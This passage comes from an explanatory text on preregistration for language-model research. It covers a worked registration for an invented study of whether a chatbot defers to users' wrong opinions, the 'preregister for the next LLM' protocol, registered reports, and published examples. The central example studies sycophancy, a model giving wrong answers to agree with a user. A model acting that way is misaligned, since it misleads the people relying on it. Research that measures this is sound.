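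For claims about robustness, Vaccaro recommends registering the whole set of prompts, models and settings and reporting every result. A study that names three models in advance and reports all three provides much better evidence than one that tests six and reports the three that worked. The plan also needs a rule for combining the results. An average suits a claim about what usually happens, as in the deference study. A developer who claims that a model refuses dangerous requests however users phrase them should register the worst result as the measure.

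The deference team registers its ten phrasings as a set and tests the average difference. It will report the result for each phrasing but won't draw conclusions from any single one, because with 68 questions per phrasing the standard error is about 4.5 points.

### The deference study's registration

The team's registration follows, with the kind of vague entry it replaces. Everything in it is invented, including the names of the models.

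| Field | Vague entry | The team's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model is sycophantic. | Accuracy is lower when the user holds a wrong opinion than when the user's neighbour holds it. |
| Model | A leading chatbot | `model-x-2026-10-15`, through the provider's programming interface, 7–11 December 2026 |
| Prompts | We will vary who holds the opinion. | Attached in full, as sent. Ten phrasings, each assigned at random to 68 questions and used in both conditions. |
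| Settings | Default settings | Temperature 1, medium reasoning effort, limit of 2,000 tokens. No system prompt, tools or memory. A new conversation for every prompt. |
| Questions | A range of factual questions | 680 new questions in the attached file, at most one from any source list. None appeared in the pilot. |
| Outcome | Deference in the replies | Share of questions answered correctly in each condition |
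| Scoring | An AI model will judge the replies. | `judge-y-2026-09-01` sees the question, answer key and reply, but not the opinion. Its instructions are attached. Two people also mark 200 random replies. If kappa between the judge and their agreed marks is below 0.8, people mark every reply. |
| Refusals and hedges | We will handle these appropriately. | Incorrect if the reply doesn't commit to the right answer. "You may well be right" is incorrect. We will also report the number of refusals and hedges in each condition. |
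| Unreadable answers and exclusions | We will remove invalid data. | We repeat a failed request or empty reply up to three times, then drop the question from both conditions. A reply that reaches the length limit without an answer is incorrect. No other exclusions. |
| Sample size | At least 500 questions | 680 questions, run once in each condition. Nobody compares the conditions before all runs are finished. |
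| Primary analysis | Standard statistical tests | An exact two-sided test on the questions whose result differs between conditions, at the 5% level |
| Decision rule | A significant difference will support the hypothesis. | Supported if the test is significant and accuracy is lower with the user's opinion. If the test is not significant and the 95% interval excludes a fall of 4 points, any fall is too small to matter. A significant difference the other way contradicts the hypothesis. Any other result is inconclusive. |
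| Pilot and earlier data | A small pilot went well. | 200 other questions, run once in each condition: 74% correct with the neighbour's opinion and 68% with the user's. We used the pilot to plan the sample size and will not add its data to the main study. We wrote 14 phrasings and dropped four as unnatural before running any. We have run the new questions without an opinion, to match well-known and less well-known mistakes, but not in either compared condition. |
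| Other analyses | We will explore the data. | Secondary: a no-opinion condition and a mixed-effects model. Exploratory: differences by subject and phrasing. |

Some entries in a preregistration look precise but are vague. "At least 500 questions" lets the team stop at 500 if the result is significant and continue if it isn't. "Default settings" may change with the provider's next update. "A significant difference will support the hypothesis" leaves out which conditions will be compared and which direction is predicted, so a team with three conditions could count any of six results as support.

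The team leaves the pilot's 200 questions out of the main sample. It went ahead with the study partly because their result was promising, so including them would bias the estimate upwards.

The decision rule separates a result that shows little deference from one that is inconclusive. If 14% of the results differ between conditions, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 points on each side of the observed fall. A fall of 3 points would support the hypothesis, with an interval from about 0.2 to 5.8. A fall of 1 point would not be significant, but the interval would end at 3.8, so the team could rule out a fall of 4 points. A fall of 2 points would be inconclusive, because the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8, which includes both 0 and 4. Without the rule, a team might report the 2-point result as "no evidence of deference" if it hoped for a safe model, or as a trend if it hoped for a striking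 paper.

### When the study departs from the plan

Plans often fail on some detail. Van Miltenburg and colleagues consider changes acceptable if the final report specifies them and gives the reasons. The report should also state what the researchers had seen when they made each change, because correcting a fault before looking at the results is much less worrying than correcting it afterwards.

Xu and Chen applied this rule strictly to their own work. Their fourth study varied the mix of answers in the data used to search for harnesses. They registered the study on the Open Science Framework but did not record one set of file hashes before the first run of the replication stage. They logged this as a deviation and reported all of the study's results as descriptive, including the analyses they had planned. Nothing suggests that this clerical lapse altered the results, but the hashes were meant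 to let outsiders check the files without relying on the researchers' word, and nobody could create that record afterwards.

Reclassifying a whole study is usually excessive. Suppose someone in the deference team notices after the runs that the answer key is wrong for six of the 680 questions, and the registration has no rule for this. Dropping the six quietly would let the results influence the analysis slightly, because the team would probably have checked the key less closely if the result had pleased it. The team should have someone who doesn't know the results check the other 674 answers by the same standard, then report the registered analysis with all 680 questions next to one without the faulty ones. If only the second is significant, the team has to say that its conclusion depends on a correction it made after seeing the data.

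## Preregistering when the model can already be tested

In its registration, the deference team states that it has not run the 680 new questions in either of the conditions it will compare. Readers have to take the team's word for this, because anyone can query a model once it is on sale. The team could have run the whole experiment, found a difference, and then registered that difference as a prediction.

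Preregistration gives the most protection when the data do not yet exist. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* quotes a definition that requires a plan "demonstrably created without access to the data". Researchers who study people can usually come close to showing this, because recruiting and paying participants leaves records. As van Miltenburg and colleagues admit, nothing stops a dishonest researcher in any field from registering a finished study. Doing this with a language model is quick and leaves little trace.

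*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes two pilot experiments whose predictions were saved beforehand in git, a system that records every change to a file. The paper calls the timestamp "a record, not a gate", since the researchers could no longer change a prediction without leaving evidence. But both pilots, including verdicts, took about 15 minutes, so someone could have run them before saving the predictions, and the timestamp wouldn't reveal it. Git also takes its dates from the researcher's own computer, so an outside registry provides better evidence.

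Running a model before registration is harmless if the registered test uses new questions or a different model, because the earlier runs are then only a pilot. If the test reuses the same questions on the same model, most of the answers will be the same as before, so a researcher who has seen one run already knows roughly what the results will be.

### Waiting for the next model

Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah suggested in June 2026 that the new element should be the model itself. Their protocol, in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, has four steps:

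1. Settle the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, along with rules that decide which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on it.

The rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on things like price, benchmark score and the share of unreadable answers. The researcher should also decide in advance what to do if the first model fails these checks or a new family appears.

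To test the protocol, they chose two tasks in which there was no effect to find. In both, the model labelled texts that people had written, and a researcher counted the labels.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 reviews of machine learning papers from 2020, before chatbots were widely available | 100 pairs of consecutive days from a diet-tracking app |
| Question | Did a person or an AI write this? | Which day had fewer calories? |
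| True result | No AI-written reviews | Second day lower about half the time |
| Counted as a false finding | At least 3% labelled "AI" | Second day chosen at least 53% of the time |
| False findings followed to the next model | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |

They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One prompt nudged the model by describing the second day as a follow-up, when healthier substitutions could mean fewer calories. Other configurations supplied worked examples, sent ten items at once or raised the temperature. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding, the researchers checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The 95% intervals for the share of false findings that did not recur are wide, at 54–87% for the reviews and 58–84% for the diaries.

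Fourteen of the models came out before the researchers registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and six came out afterwards. GPT-5.4, the last model released before registration, had produced seven false findings. Six of them did not recur on Grok 4.20, which the researchers treated as the first eligible release. The protocol adds little delay, since someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model.

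### Chance and the 53% threshold

The diary result is much weaker evidence than it looks. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. If one model's result were unrelated to the next one's, we would therefore expect about 31% of the false findings to recur by luck. Of the 44 false findings, 12 (27%) recurred.

The paper's full results allow a more direct check. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached 53%. This is a little below 31%, perhaps because every model judged the same 100 pairs, and a model that judged most of them correctly would stay close to the true figure of 49%. So a false finding on one model hardly raised the chance of a false finding on the next. The registered test has the same weakness. Grok 4.20 produced false findings in three of the 11 diary configurations and two of the 11 review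 configurations. Picking configurations at random would have given about 1.8 recurrences out of seven, and one occurred.

Most of the diary findings were probably noise, and new diaries would have shown this just as well as a new model. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional one-sided test would require 59%, and say they chose a lower threshold to detect a shift of about three points. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

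Two configurations account for 10 of the 12 recurrences, and they show how arbitrary the threshold is. One supplied worked examples, which could well push different models in the same direction. The other used the plain prompt with a lower *top-p*, a setting that restricts a model to its most likely next words. At temperature zero the model already picks the most likely word, so lowering *top-p* should make little difference. The results with and without the change never differed by more than four points, yet false findings recurred in five of seven cases with it and in none of five without it.

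The results of the review task support the protocol better. Only 12% of its usable combinations (23 of 197) reached the threshold, and 26% of those (six) recurred. The configurations therefore seem to have had some effect common to the models, though six recurrences are too few to measure it well. Changing the model also removed some large errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 13% of the reviews "AI" when it received ten at a time, while the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled none.

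The choice of eligible models matters a great deal. One prompt, which described AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases, produced a false finding in all five OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but usually not in the next model from another company. A researcher who had registered only OpenAI's models could have kept the false finding through four of the next five releases. Thomas and colleagues advise including models from several developers, and report that at least half of the false findings failed to carry over even within a single developer's models.

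They also answer the objection that a researcher could get the same protection by waiting for a newer model without registering anything. Four of the six later models still gave a false finding under at least one configuration, and a researcher who is free to try different configurations needs to find only one that does. This is a good answer despite the problem with the threshold. The protection comes from committing to one configuration before seeing how the new model responds to it.

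### When a model counts as released

The protocol assumes that nobody can query the new model at registration. But Grok 4.20 was live by 10 March, 15 days before the registration, according to the *Release Notes* (2026) of its developer, SpaceXSI. The study's rule relied on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Grok 4.20* page gives the release date as 31 March, six days after the registration.

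Nothing suggests that the researchers tried the model early, and the version may have changed between the two dates. The conclusion would barely change if Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, replaced Grok, because none of GPT-5.4's seven false findings recurred on Opus 4.7. But a less careful researcher could have used those 15 days to find a configuration that gave the result they wanted. A registration should define release as the first day that anyone outside the company can use the model through any channel. Researchers should also state whether they had early access, which employees of AI companies and outside testers often have.

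### Claims about one model and claims about many

In both tasks the claim was about the reviews or the diaries, and the model was only an instrument. Using a different model is a fair way to test such a claim, just as a second thermometer is a fair way to check a reported fever. But the deference study makes a claim about the model itself. If `model-x` defers to users and its successor doesn't, the team may have reported a false positive, or the developer may have fixed the problem.

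Thomas and colleagues checked that their protocol keeps real effects. They resampled the diary data so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs, and the next model detected the difference about as often as the original model did when they measured it again. This is reassuring for annotation, but it is little evidence about effects in a model's own behaviour, which can disappear when the model changes.

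The protocol therefore suits a claim about a class of models, such as "current chatbots from the leading developers defer to users". The first eligible release is only one member of that class, so a researcher could preregister a test of the next five releases instead. At the pace of 2025 and 2026, five releases would have taken about two months to come out.

### New questions and new ratings

A researcher who makes a claim about one model can test the same model again on new questions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest following up a result with a registered test on newly collected items. This works only if the researcher settles everything else about the test first. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports a study in which machine learning researchers tried a registration template on a sample prediction exercise and were then interviewed. Without the template, several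 of them might have reported biased estimates of how well their models would do on new data.

If the same team writes the new questions, registers the study and runs the model, readers still have to take the team's word for what it did. A third party can remove most of that doubt. For the deference study, a group at another university could write the questions to the team's specification, publish a hash of the file and keep the file private until the registration was public. The group would then run the team's registered script once and send back every reply. Even if the team had spent months experimenting on `model-x`, it could not have tuned its prompts to questions it had never seen.

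This arrangement needs a partner who can write good questions and has no stake in the result. The team also can't check for faulty questions until after the run, so the registration should include a rule for correcting them.

If the model's outputs already exist, researchers can still preregister how people will rate them, as Van Miltenburg and colleagues propose for human evaluations and error analyses. This suits a study of flattery, where the result depends on ratings that nobody has made yet. It would help very little in the deference study, because anyone who reads "Sydney" can tell how it will be rated. It also does not prevent a researcher from choosing which outputs to send to the raters.

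### Registered reports

A *registered report* is a paper that a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the study takes place. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013. *Introducing Registered Reports at Language Learning* (Marsden, Morgan-Short and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

At stage one, the authors submit the introduction, hypotheses and a full protocol with all materials and planned analyses. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the design can answer it, and the authors revise. If the editors are satisfied, they grant *in-principle acceptance*, a commitment to publish whatever the study finds as long as the authors follow the protocol. The authors collect data only after receiving this acceptance.

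At stage two, researchers submit the same paper with results and a discussion added. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the protocol and that the conclusions are reasonable. They can't reject the paper over the question or methods they already accepted. Researchers may add other analyses if they label them as exploratory, though reviewers can reject any that seem unsound.

A plain preregistration commits only the researchers to their plan, whereas a registered report also commits the journal to publishing the study even if it finds no effect. Reviewers also critique the design while the researchers can still change it. Reviewers of the deference study could have asked for the third-party condition before the team ran anything, instead of complaining afterwards that it was missing.

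Marsden and colleagues also argue that the format discourages authors from collecting data early. Stage-one review almost always changes the materials or procedure, so any data collected beforehand would be wasted, and authors have to supply date-stamped data files. The risk of wasted data is a strong deterrent when the data come from 200 volunteers in a laboratory, but a weak one when they can be replaced with an afternoon's computing. A date stamp on the final run also doesn't show whether there were earlier runs.

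Reviewers can restore much of the protection that preregistration offers by requiring substantial changes to the study's design. If they replace half of the phrasings or ask for questions from an outside group, a configuration that the researchers tuned in private may no longer give the result they wanted. Reviewers could also make acceptance conditional on a second test with the next eligible model.

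Review takes time, however, and a commercial model may become unavailable before a study of it is finished. SpaceXSI deprecated one of its voice models on 14 October 2026, 11 weeks after releasing it. Researchers planning a registered report on a commercial model should therefore agree on a substitute with the journal at stage one.

### Registering an audit of existing results

Some studies have to use existing data because they are about existing results. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) asked whether the ranking of two systems can reverse when neither system changes a single answer. They mostly studied programs that extract relations from documents, such as who was born where. They kept each program's predictions fixed and changed the scoring.

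Each of 57 checks compared two programs on how much better they did with relations stated in one sentence than with relations spread over several. The order of the two programs reversed in 13 checks. Ten of those reversals came from the choice between one fixed confidence cut-off for all programs and the cut-off each program normally uses. The other three came from switching to a corrected answer key, and none came from changing the scoring formula. Because so many reversals share one cause, 13 out of 57 is a poor guide to how often rankings reverse in general.

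Lu and colleagues also retested three published claims that one program beats another, using retrained copies of the programs and a corrected answer key. The original key had missed many true relations, so programs lost points for finding them. With the corrected key, one claim reversed and another held with about a third of the original margin. The third had already failed to reproduce with the original key. When the researchers retrained the two programs in the reversed claim on corrected data, the published order returned. The reversal therefore shows that a narrow lead can depend on the answer key, but not which program is better.

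They fixed their plan on 3 October 2026 and acknowledge that it "locks the analysis protocol, not the data". All three comparisons they registered as confirmatory used at least some data from existing runs. Two gave significant results that they stand by. They downgraded the third to preliminary because the direction of the effect varied between training runs. The 13 reversals were exploratory from the start. They also reported failed predictions. In one case, they expected a correlation of at least 0.7 but found −0.96, and concluded that the test was too badly designed to count for or against the prediction.

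The researchers had logged 147 amendments to their plan by the time they published. A plan changed that often can't have constrained them very tightly, and it gives readers little assurance that they formed their hypotheses before looking at the data. It is mainly useful for showing which analyses they added late and which predictions failed.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether language models act on their own moral judgements, labels amendments by what the researchers had seen when they made them. Some are labelled "before any model data" and others "before computation", which means the data were on disk but nobody had run the analysis in question. When the researchers changed something after seeing data, the paper reports the verdict under both the old choice and the new one.

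### A second model for the deference study

The deference team wrote its own 680 questions and has already run them without an opinion in the prompt, so an outside group can no longer withhold them until registration. The team can at least publish the provider's usage records for its account. Running every question in both conditions takes 1,360 requests, and a run of that size before the registration date would appear in the records. The team could hide it by using a second account, but that would be deliberate fraud rather than the self-deception most researchers fall into.

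The team also registers a follow-up on the next model in the same product line to be publicly released through any channel. Suppose, with invented figures, that accuracy on `model-x` is 4 points lower when the wrong opinion is the user's, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 6.8 points. On the next model it is 1 point lower, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8. The finding about `model-x` stands, because the follow-up tested a different system. The team can't claim that the whole product line defers to users. It also can't claim that the newer model defers less, because the interval for the 3-point difference between the models runs from about −1 to 7.

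## Evidence and objections on preregistration

Preregistration requires researchers to write a registration, keep to it and report every departure. Most of the evidence on whether the benefits justify this work comes from psychology, and it is more mixed than advocates tend to suggest. Critics in natural language processing and economics argue that experiments in their fields differ too much from those in psychology for preregistration to carry over.

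### What happened in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis, looking only at the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but 44% of the registered reports.

The two groups differed in more than format. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often undertake because they doubt the original result. Authors may also save the format for risky hypotheses, since the journal will publish the study either way, and those who volunteer for it may already be more careful. Nobody assigned papers to formats at random, so we can't attribute the whole 52-point gap to registration. Even so, the 96% success rate in the ordinary papers is implausibly high on its own. If every hypothesis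 in those papers had been true, and every study had matched the 92% average power of the Open Science Collaboration's replications, about 8% of the tests should still have come out negative.

Effect sizes show a similar difference. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median correlation of 0.36 in studies without preregistration and 0.16 in preregistered ones. Here too, the two groups of studies may differ in topic and age. Larger samples in the preregistered studies could also explain part of the gap, because they let small effects reach significance.

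Vaccaro cites both papers, and a third by van den Akker and colleagues (2024), as early evidence that the reforms are working. The third doesn't support that reading, because it found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects in 193 preregistered psychology studies than in 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and their authors more often reported a power analysis.

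Much of the difference Scheel and colleagues found may come from the journal's promise to publish, which a plain preregistration lacks. The comparisons can't confirm this, but they make it risky to cite results about registered reports as evidence for plain preregistration.

Researchers also often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The departures mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis, which are choices a researcher could vary to p-hack. The plans made the departures possible to find, but finding them took a separate research project. These were some of the first preregistered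 studies in the field, and later ones may be better.

### Cheap experiments and shared code

According to Vaccaro, the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, doubt that registration has much benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". They argue that registration suits experiments with high fixed costs. Vaccaro replies that high costs used to stop researchers from trying one version after another, so cheap experiments need registration more. Reanalysing published studies is also nearly free, yet researchers widely endorse PROSPERO, a registry for reviews of existing literature, because a reviewer can keep changing which studies to include until the review gives the desired result.

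Vaccaro's argument is stronger, but Horton and colleagues do address the problem. The February 2026 version of their paper calls it "prompt hacking" and proposes running many variants of the prompt and publishing the code. They demonstrate the first remedy with a survey question from 1986, in which a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They asked GPT-4 whether this was fair, giving it six political outlooks and four price rises. They then repeated the experiment in ten other languages, with ten similar scenarios, and with ten more intended to draw different answers. GPT-4 wrote all twenty scenarios, so the researchers had only partial control over the wording.

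A result that depends on one lucky phrasing is unlikely to hold up across many prompt variants. But researchers still decide which variants to run, which model to use and when to stop. They could limit this freedom by registering the set of variants beforehand, which would take only a few lines.

The two sides are also discussing different kinds of study. Horton and colleagues use models to explore ideas about people, much as an economist uses a simplified mathematical model, and they expect experiments on people to test whatever they find. A false lead then wastes a little time, and registration matters for the human experiment that follows. The deference team's claim is about the model itself, so no later experiment on people would expose a mistake.

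Vaccaro also considers the view that publishing code is enough protection, because anyone can rerun an experiment on a model. Code lets others repeat the final analysis, but it doesn't show what the researchers tried before. If the deference team had tested 14 phrasings and kept the ten with the largest drop in accuracy, its code would reproduce the inflated drop. A sceptic could expose the problem by testing new phrasings for a few dollars, which is an advantage over research on people. But someone has to run that test, and reviewers with a deadline seldom will.

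### Exploration before registration

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the fullest case against preregistration. Most of it is a dialogue between Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. The paper openly gives more space to the doubts because van Miltenburg and colleagues had already set out the advantages.

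Socart imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. Hippocrates suspects that the heart is the seat of compassion and the brain the seat of reason. After a first look at the soldiers, he registers only the hypothesis about the brain. Registration would then make the study look rigorous even though it left out the negative result about the heart.

The harm from looking at data before registering depends on how much of the data the researcher has seen. If Hippocrates forms his hypothesis on one soldier and tests it on the other nine, the test is sound, and his only fault is not reporting the idea he dropped. If he looks at all ten first, the registration is worthless. Vaccaro's template includes a field for pilot work for this reason. A dishonest researcher can still lie in that field, but the lie would have to be specific and on a public record. For some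 claims about language models, testing on a model released after the registration offers stronger protection.

Zeny suggests requiring registration before the data exist. Socart answers that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and few papers in natural language processing introduce a new dataset. Zeny thinks more new test data would be welcome anyway. Zeny is probably right for behavioural experiments on models, because the items are usually short questions that a team can write. The requirement is much harder to meet when studying, say, a rare language with only one annotated collection of texts.

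### Surprising findings

Søgaard and colleagues also worry that registration will draw researchers towards safe, predictable questions. Their example is a 2019 study of multilingual BERT, an early language model trained on text in many languages. The study found that the model could transfer what it had learned in one language to another, even one in a different script, and that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed those findings in advance, or known that structure would matter more than, for instance, the languages' family history.

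Zeny replies that such a study is exploratory and wouldn't need registering. Vaccaro makes the same point about chance discoveries, and adds that a surprise becomes more believable if researchers label it as one and then confirm it in a registered follow-up. This settles what the rules require, but Socart's real concern is prestige. If registered papers look more trustworthy and get accepted more easily, supervisors will steer students towards studies that suit registration. Zeny would welcome that bias, but researchers understand language models so poorly that they should probably be wary of it.

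It can also be hard to distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. After seeing a result, a researcher can search the literature for a paper that predicted it and present the study as a test of that prediction. If the study was registered, the timestamp reveals this. But if only confirmatory studies have to be registered, a researcher can call the same work exploratory or confirmatory, whichever is more convenient.

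Socart even partly defends changing the hypothesis after seeing the results. In the example, Ann and Bob both expect one technique for training models to beat its rivals, and both find that another does better on three datasets. Ann reports the actual winner and says, a little vaguely, that she had expected it. Bob keeps trying datasets until he finds three on which his favourite wins, and reports those. Ann has misdescribed her reasoning, but Bob has misled readers about the technique, so a rule that punished Ann might lead more researchers to do what Bob did. Zeny proposes letting Ann reclassify her study as exploratory, and Søgaard and colleagues adopt this solution. It works only if reviewers don't judge the study less favourably because it is labelled exploratory.

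### Negative results and early commitments

Although advocates often say that preregistration helps negative results get published, Søgaard and colleagues suspect it could make them harder to publish, partly because of how researchers in the field phrase their claims. To show that a technique can improve the classification of opinions in text, a researcher needs only one setting in which it does. Showing that it can't would require testing every version of the technique on every dataset, and preregistration doesn't make that easier.

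That is true of claims about what a technique can do, but a good registration would instead contain a prediction that a particular version raises accuracy on a particular dataset by at least a stated amount. A result can contradict that prediction as easily as support it. The deference team's decision rule lets the team reach a negative result about one model and one set of questions without testing every chatbot.

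Two further objections concern researchers' motives. Someone who has publicly predicted a result may defend it more stubbornly, and so have more reason to p-hack. Researchers may also rush to register ideas in order to claim them, discouraging others who would have done the work sooner or better. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had already responded to the second objection, noting that researchers can keep a registration private until they finish. As Søgaard and colleagues note, private registrations can't stop two groups from unknowingly doing the same study, but the field may benefit from having both.

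Søgaard and colleagues offer the first of these as a possibility, without data. Registered reports give some reason to doubt it, since more than half reported that their first hypothesis had failed. However, these researchers had less to lose than most by reporting a failure, because the journal had already accepted the paper.

### The cost of being wrong

Søgaard and colleagues' broadest argument is that measures that reduce the risk of false positives also tend to reduce true positives. Suppose one test has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. A researcher who makes three independent attempts has an 88% chance of detecting a real effect at least once, and a 14% chance of at least one false alarm if there is none. Where mistakes do little harm and others correct them quickly, this researcher may well be more useful to the field than one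 who makes a single attempt.

Søgaard and colleagues argue that a false positive in most research on language wastes computing and working hours, whereas in medicine it can lead to deaths. They therefore propose to limit preregistration to research where errors have serious consequences, such as work on systems that support legal or medical decisions. Reviewers would assess the plan and its ethics together before the work began, and a venue could reject an unregistered paper if it was confirmatory and the stakes were high. Researchers could still ask for such a paper to be accepted as explicitly exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues add that the training of very large language models should perhaps be registered too, because others can't easily repeat it.

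The trade-off exists only if a researcher is limited to one attempt, and registration doesn't impose that limit. The researcher can make all three attempts and register three tests, or register one and report the other two as exploratory. Readers then learn that there were three attempts, and the field keeps any findings from the other two.

In reply, *Resource papers as registered reports*, a short 2023 letter by van Miltenburg, concedes that the risk is often lower than in medicine but argues that mistakes can still have significant consequences. A badly designed project wastes computing power and the time and effort of researchers, volunteers, paid annotators and consultants. Review before the work starts can prevent this waste. It also lets reviewers raise ethical problems while they can still be fixed, which may no longer be possible once the paper is finished.

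Van Miltenburg then proposes something narrower than the 2021 paper, which had recommended registered reports for nearly every kind of paper in the field. One journal, the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology*, would try them for new datasets and benchmarks. Authors would run a small pilot and then submit a plan that covered:

- the purpose of the resource, including, for a benchmark, a definition of the skill it should measure
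- its contents and how the authors would make sure it had the right properties
- the method of building it
- the rights and welfare of annotators and of people whose data it contained
- storage and maintenance.

Reviewers would judge the plan and then the finished resource, as with any registered report. The letter leaves open details such as whether the journal should publish the plans and whether the second round of review should be anonymous. Small projects could skip this process, because the paperwork might not be worth the effort.

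By one influential account, preregistration is valuable mainly because it lets others judge whether a test could have falsified a prediction. In the letter, Van Miltenburg also concedes that this often doesn't apply in natural language processing, since a dataset, for example, contains no prediction to test. He acknowledges that registration may add administrative work, whereas the 2021 paper said it added little. He doesn't go through the remaining objections because, he argues, both sides already agree that registration can help and only need to settle under what conditions.

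This is a good argument for early review of benchmarks, and it avoids most of Socart's complaints because the builder of a benchmark has no hypothesis to protect. A reviewer who had seen the plan for SWE-bench Verified might have asked whether the tests would accept a correct solution that used a different function name. The argument about waste is weaker for an experiment that costs a few dollars to run, although in the deference study most of the effort goes into writing 680 good questions.

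### Weak theories

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, raise a different objection, that preregistration does not improve theories. A statistical test is informative about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction being tested. When the theory and the prediction are only loosely connected, even a clean test does little to support or undermine the theory. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that much of natural language processing reports effects without explaining them, so one might reasonably want theory to come first.

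In the deference study, the predicted drop in accuracy could mean that the model defers to its user, or that it takes a mention of the neighbour as a sign of doubt. Preregistering the prediction can't show which explanation is correct. The team designed extra prompts to separate the two by thinking about the explanations, and filling in a preregistration form would not have replaced that thinking.

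The registered result is still useful despite this objection. People who use the chatbot have reason to care whether it gives more wrong answers when they are mistaken, whatever the cause. Registration protects that descriptive claim from selective reporting. It also makes theorists less likely to spend years explaining an effect that doesn't exist.

### Two registered studies of language models

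In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) asked whether a model could stand in for people in psychology experiments. They started with the 28 studies that the replication project Many Labs 2 had repeated. Before collecting data, they excluded 14 because these relied on pictures, handwriting or other things a text-only model couldn't use. They registered a plan to give the other 14 to GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each, and to analyse the answers largely as Many Labs 2 had.

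Six of the planned analyses proved impossible. One study compares the moral views of liberals and conservatives, but the model described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of 1,030 runs and never as liberal. In another, people choose between $50 and a kiss from a film star, with both offered either for certain or at a 1% chance. The model chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs. Park and colleagues say that they hadn't considered the possibility of such uniform answers when they registered. They reported the six failures, named the pattern the "correct answer" effect, and labelled the follow-up studies as exploratory.

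The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight studies the researchers could analyse, or 37.5%. Without the registered list of 14, readers could not have known whether a team had left out the other six. The list also lets readers recalculate the rate, which falls to 3 in 14, or 21%, if all six count as failures. The film-star study arguably should count as a failure, since the odds of winning made no difference to the model's choice. But the comparison of liberals with conservatives was impossible because the sample contained no liberals. The plan had no rule for how to count such studies, and twenty trial runs of each study would have shown that it needed one.

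The second example is a Turing test, in which a person exchanges messages with a human and a machine and has to decide which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first ran an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts. They picked the best performers, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA 3.1, with a prompt that told the model to act like an introverted young person who uses internet slang. They then registered their hypotheses and tested these choices on 126 students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. As a check on the judges, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often the judge took the machine for the human in five-minute games:

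| Machine | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |

Registration separated the search for a good prompt from the test of that prompt on new judges. It also made clear which patterns in the data were exploratory. For example, gender was related to how well judges did among Prolific workers but not among students. Jones and Bergen reported this as one of several exploratory analyses with no consistent result. An unregistered paper on Prolific workers alone could have presented it as a main finding.

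Preregistration couldn't ensure that the pass mark was a good one. Under the registered hypothesis, a machine passes if judges do not pick out the human significantly more often than chance, which makes passing easier in a smaller study. Among Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona fooled judges in only 42% of 76 games, but this was not significantly below 50%, because the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 53%. Jones and Bergen recognise that it is difficult to confirm that there is no difference, and they also tested whether machines did significantly better than 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona did so in both groups, which is enough to show that this model passes in five-minute conversations. LLaMA with the persona did so only among Prolific workers.

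An earlier registered test also shows how much the design can matter. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each judge talk to one partner, either a person or a machine. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, but they called real people human more often. In that design, a score near 50% doesn't mean that judges couldn't tell the machine from a person, as it would if they had to choose between the two.

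Jones and Bergen separately registered a third study, with 15-minute games. They had to use GPT-5 because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5, the model that had done best, and they reported the substitution. The longer games answer the complaint that five minutes is too short, but not for GPT-4.5.

### Whether registration should be compulsory

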